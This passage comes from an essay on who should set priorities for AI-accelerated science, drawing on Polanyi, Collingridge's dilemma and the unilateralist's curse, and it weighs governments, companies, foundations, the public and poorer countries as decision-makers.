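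Polanyi also argued that nobody can foresee what research will be good for. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he wrote, "you cannot shape it." In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about practical uses of relativity. Neither could think of any, though the United States dropped the atomic bomb seven months later.

### Where Polanyi's premises fail

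Polanyi compared scientists to helpers working on a jigsaw puzzle that they can all see. Today, companies hold some of the most important information and don't share it. Anthropic kept much of the evidence on its research speed out of METR's report, and CuspAI has exclusive rights to train AI on two major archives of crystal structures.

In Polanyi's picture of science, researchers can also act without asking anyone's permission. A theorist with a laptop still can, but a scientist who needs 100,000 hours of chip time has to persuade whoever owns the chips. Tomašev and colleagues expect this dependence to grow, because once AI makes new ideas very easy to produce, the laboratories and money for testing them will be scarce. They propose markets in which scientists and AI agents negotiate for these resources. Polanyi also compared science to a market, but he thought scientists responded to each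 other's results instead of to prices. Prices favour whoever has the most money, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that someone would have to design the markets deliberately to fund research for the public good.

Concentration can also outlast the people who caused it. Jeannot points out that priorities change with governments, but the machines a government builds remain and limit what its successors can do.

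Polanyi judges research by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. The most serious gap in these criteria is that none of them covers harm to people outside science. His own example, the atomic bomb, killed people who had no part in physics. Choosing a bad problem in chemistry mostly wastes the chemist's own time, but a virologist who chooses a dangerous one may put strangers at risk, and scientific opinion has no special authority over how much risk they should accept.

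Polanyi's doubts about prediction also apply more narrowly than they seem to, because he set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, where much of the work on AI for science now happens. A funder can decide that biologists could use a bigger database of peptides without foreseeing a discovery like the theory of relativity.

His argument remains strong for basic research that needs little equipment and can't easily hurt anyone, such as number theory. For other research, it is a good argument for sharing computing time and data widely, so that more people can work on the puzzle.

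### The other candidates

The case for letting elected governments decide is that taxpayers provide much of the money, voters can remove the people who spend it, and only governments can make rules that bind companies. Polanyi quotes, and disagrees with, a 1946 memorandum in which the heads of British universities said the government had "not only the right, but the duty" to see that universities covered every field the nation needed. The main objection today is that politicians favour quick results and national advantage, and the American and British lists reflect both. Voters can correct this only slowly, since few of them choose a government for its research priorities. The reply is that voters can't correct a company's research plan at all.

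AI companies know best what their systems can do, own much of the computing power and can act within weeks. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that they may point AI towards profitable products and away from neglected diseases, the environment and fundamental knowledge. In October 2026 the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence also warned about companies choosing which researchers interpret their AI's results. This could leave other mathematicians with less say and encourage the chosen ones to adopt the company's priorities.

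*Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026), which reports the warning, suggests separating ownership from service. A university can rent a company's model and still own the institution, the records and the choice of questions. This works only if the university can switch suppliers, so it should keep its data in a form that other models can use.

Foundations can support unpopular work for decades because they face neither elections nor shareholders, and they give scientists another source of funding when a ministry turns them down. Critics object that nobody elected them and that some donors stand to gain from what they fund. Defenders can reply that a foundation can't force anyone to do anything, and that several foundations with different aims add variety to the research that gets funded. That reply is persuasive when the research is a malaria vaccine, but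 weak when it endangers people who never agreed to it.

The public has the strongest claim to decide what science is for. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) tests this claim by imagining an AI that understands human values perfectly. Even if that AI always chose correctly, letting it set the main priorities would bypass the discussion through which a community works out what it cares about. AI could still propose research agendas, and people could delegate routine choices to it.

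Under Weinberg's distinction, specialists can judge whether a project will work while others judge whether it is worth doing. This helps answer the usual objection to involving the public, that most people can't tell a promising project from a hopeless one. Polanyi thought the public could not take part in the setting where scientists make discoveries, but people don't need to know how to grow cells to say whether they would rather have a malaria vaccine or a better battery. The more a project could hurt people outside science, the weaker the case for leaving the decision to scientists, a company or a donor.

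### Collingridge's dilemma

Whoever chooses which sciences to speed up has to do so before the effects are clear. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to change early on, when people don't yet know what harm it will do, but slow and expensive to change by the time they can see the harm.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could predict the air pollution it would cause. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but cars are difficult to change because so many other technologies depend on them.

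Collingridge preferred decisions that people can correct, because he thought better forecasting would not solve this. A decision is correctable if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it costs little. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list some of the rules that follow, such as keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and choosing low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, all of which apply to a very large AI data centre.

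Rapid adoption makes problems harder to correct. Suppose a funder takes six months to notice a problem with a new research tool and another six to act. By then, a tenth of laboratories will depend on the tool if they adopt it steadily over ten years, but two-thirds will if they adopt it over 18 months. A government that revises its list of priorities once a year, as the American order requires, could easily act too late. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) observes that AI is already outpacing many of the discussions among governments, funders and publishers about its use in research.

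For a field moving at that speed, keeping decisions correctable would mean checking results every few months and buying computing time under short contracts from more than one supplier. It would also mean paying some laboratories to keep working without the new tool. Those laboratories could notice the tool's errors, and the field could fall back on their methods if the tool failed. All this costs money, and competition discourages it. Collingridge thought that rivals tend to race along one path instead of exploring others, and that experts committed to a technology often shield it from criticism.

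Croy objects that a funder can't know how much flexibility to pay for without some idea of what might go wrong, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge thought impossible. A less flexible route may also be better when a goal is urgent, such as a cure for AIDS. Croy recommends that funders support some easily corrected options rather than require every option to be correctable.

This is sensible advice for most research tools, but it doesn't help with the few steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a method for making a virus more dangerous. A check on those steps is useful only if it comes beforehand, and the number of people who are free to take such a step matters.

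### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five foundations are each considering whether to release a powerful model for designing viruses. Releasing it would do £10 million more harm than good, but none of them knows this. They estimate its net value at −£32 million, −£20 million, −£8 million, −£5 million and +£15 million. The average estimate is correct, but the fifth foundation releases the model because its own estimate is positive.

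Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this happens even when everyone is careful and wants the best for the world. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead with a harmful project is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is each actor's chance of mistaking the harmful project for a good one, and N is the number of actors, who judge independently. In one example, the typical error is as large as the harm, which makes p about 16%.

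| Number of actors able to go ahead | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The highest bidder at an auction often pays too much for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors share their evidence, demand a stronger case for acting when more of them could act, or take a vote. If the five foundations followed a majority vote, the chance that the model is released would fall from 58% to about 3%.

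Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who decided the project was dangerous and never developed the ability to carry it out. It also leaves out the people who would live with the results. A vote among the leading AI companies on how fast to go would have both faults.

The unilateralist's curse applies when one actor can speed up a field alone and the step affects everyone and is hard to reverse, as when someone publishes a dangerous method. It mostly doesn't apply to spending on a whole science, because a single foundation can rarely speed up all of chemistry. It also doesn't explain why a company would knowingly take a risk for profit, since the curse is about honest mistakes. A funder with a plan for a malaria vaccine shouldn't wait for a majority to agree, because a good project needs only one backer.

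Requiring everyone's approval creates the opposite problem. If five bodies must all approve a good project and each has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 58%. Collingridge wanted the groups with an interest in a technology to share power, each with a veto. That would make dangerous projects rarer but would also stop many good ones.

*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, objects that people who acted alone have often done great good, citing Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that people already conform too much and that another reason to conform would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed their advice. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes more than their failures, and that modern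 science rewards independence much more than it once did. Both sides can be right if scientists remain free to disagree about everything but accept a joint decision on the few irreversible steps.

### Checks and their record

Several procedures could make these decisions better, whoever takes them. The evidence that they work is thin.

The American and British governments and the Institute for Progress have all published reasons for their lists, so outsiders can see, for example, that neither government systematically asked who else would do the work. No government seems to have dropped a field yet because the published reasons for it were weak.

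The nearest precedent for reviewing risks before funding research is a pause that scientists organised themselves. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on how the research could continue. A group of journals later agreed to screen papers for information that is easy to misuse, but this screening happens after the research is done. It is hard to tell how much harm funders' own reviews have prevented, partly because there is no record of accidents that didn't happen.

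**Funders could tie money for acceleration to money for safeguards.** The Dutch nanotechnology programme NanoNext had to include research on risks and on the technology's effects on society. Rathenau Instituut's *Do not only apply precaution afterwards* recommends making such requirements a condition of funding, but it doesn't report what the Dutch research achieved. Reserving a fixed share of funding for such research is easy to enforce, but it may pay for reports that nobody uses. A funder could instead hold back half of a grant for designing chemicals until a laboratory is ready to test them for toxicity.

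Funders can award money in stages and set conditions for stopping. The small Genesis teams have to show that AI helps before they can compete for larger grants. This condition concerns usefulness, not danger, and it is too early to judge the results. SPICE, a British project on cooling the planet, came closer to having a safety condition. Its funders required an independent panel to review a planned outdoor test, in which the team would have pumped water up a pipe to a balloon. The team cancelled the test in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application, but continued its laboratory and computer work.

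**Citizens' panels.** In 2008 a British research council held public workshops on nanotechnology in medicine and used what it heard in its call for proposals. Participants could influence how the money was spent because the council had not yet committed it. Genus and Stirling cite criticism that many such exercises have little influence because officials make the key commitments elsewhere. No government appears to have let a citizens' panel help choose which sciences to speed up with AI. Britain's promised consultation came after ministers had chosen the first five fields.

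**International consultation.** Governments have agreed on narrow limits, such as the ban on blinding lasers, but there is no clear case of a government changing its scientific priorities after consulting others. If countries rely only on national rules, the most permissive government can end up deciding for everyone, which is a form of the unilateralist's curse. Giving every country a veto would block too much research. A modest first step would be for governments to notify others before funding research that could cause a pandemic, and to answer objections publicly without being bound by them.

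### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have no leading AI company and little influence over what such companies do, but they share many of the risks. Suppose a biology programme is expected to save 100,000 lives and cause 40,000 deaths through accidents and misuse, for a net gain of 60,000 lives worldwide. A country with 10% of the world's people might bear 10% of the risk, or 4,000 deaths. If it is poor and the new drugs arrive late, it might get only 2% of the benefit, or 2,000 lives saved. The programme would then cause 2,000 more deaths in that country than it prevented there, despite its net benefit to the world.

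In this illustration, the country breaks even once it gets 4% of the benefit. An agreement to sell it the drugs at a low price from the start could therefore be worth more to it than a seat on an advisory committee. Without such an agreement, the benefits could take decades to reach the country.

Some risks and burdens of research fall on particular places. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that communities take part in decisions when an experiment could endanger them, or when a discovery draws on their data, environment or biological resources. It also suggests benefit-sharing agreements and a right to appeal against research decisions. A right to appeal does little to protect a community unless the community can use it before the experiment starts.

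Countries without frontier AI may have more bargaining power than they seem to, because AI still depends on things that software can't supply. Tomašev and colleagues note that drug trials need volunteers from varied populations to show that a treatment works for everyone, and that the supply of rare earth elements, which go into strong magnets, is highly concentrated. A country that hosts a trial could require the drug company to supply the drug there as soon as regulators approve it. The company might move the trial to a less demanding country, so neighbouring countries would do better to negotiate together. Holding out for too long could also delay treatment for their own patients.

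These countries can also choose for themselves which slow stages of research to speed up. A health ministry that can't afford to train a leading model may be able to pay for a trial network, train drug regulators or collect data on a disease that richer countries neglect. If AI makes promising drugs plentiful, the ability to test them will become more valuable. These choices don't give a country much say over how fast AI itself advances. Even a country with scarce minerals or many patients could probably do little alone to change that pace, and one with neither has to rely on agreements that others make.
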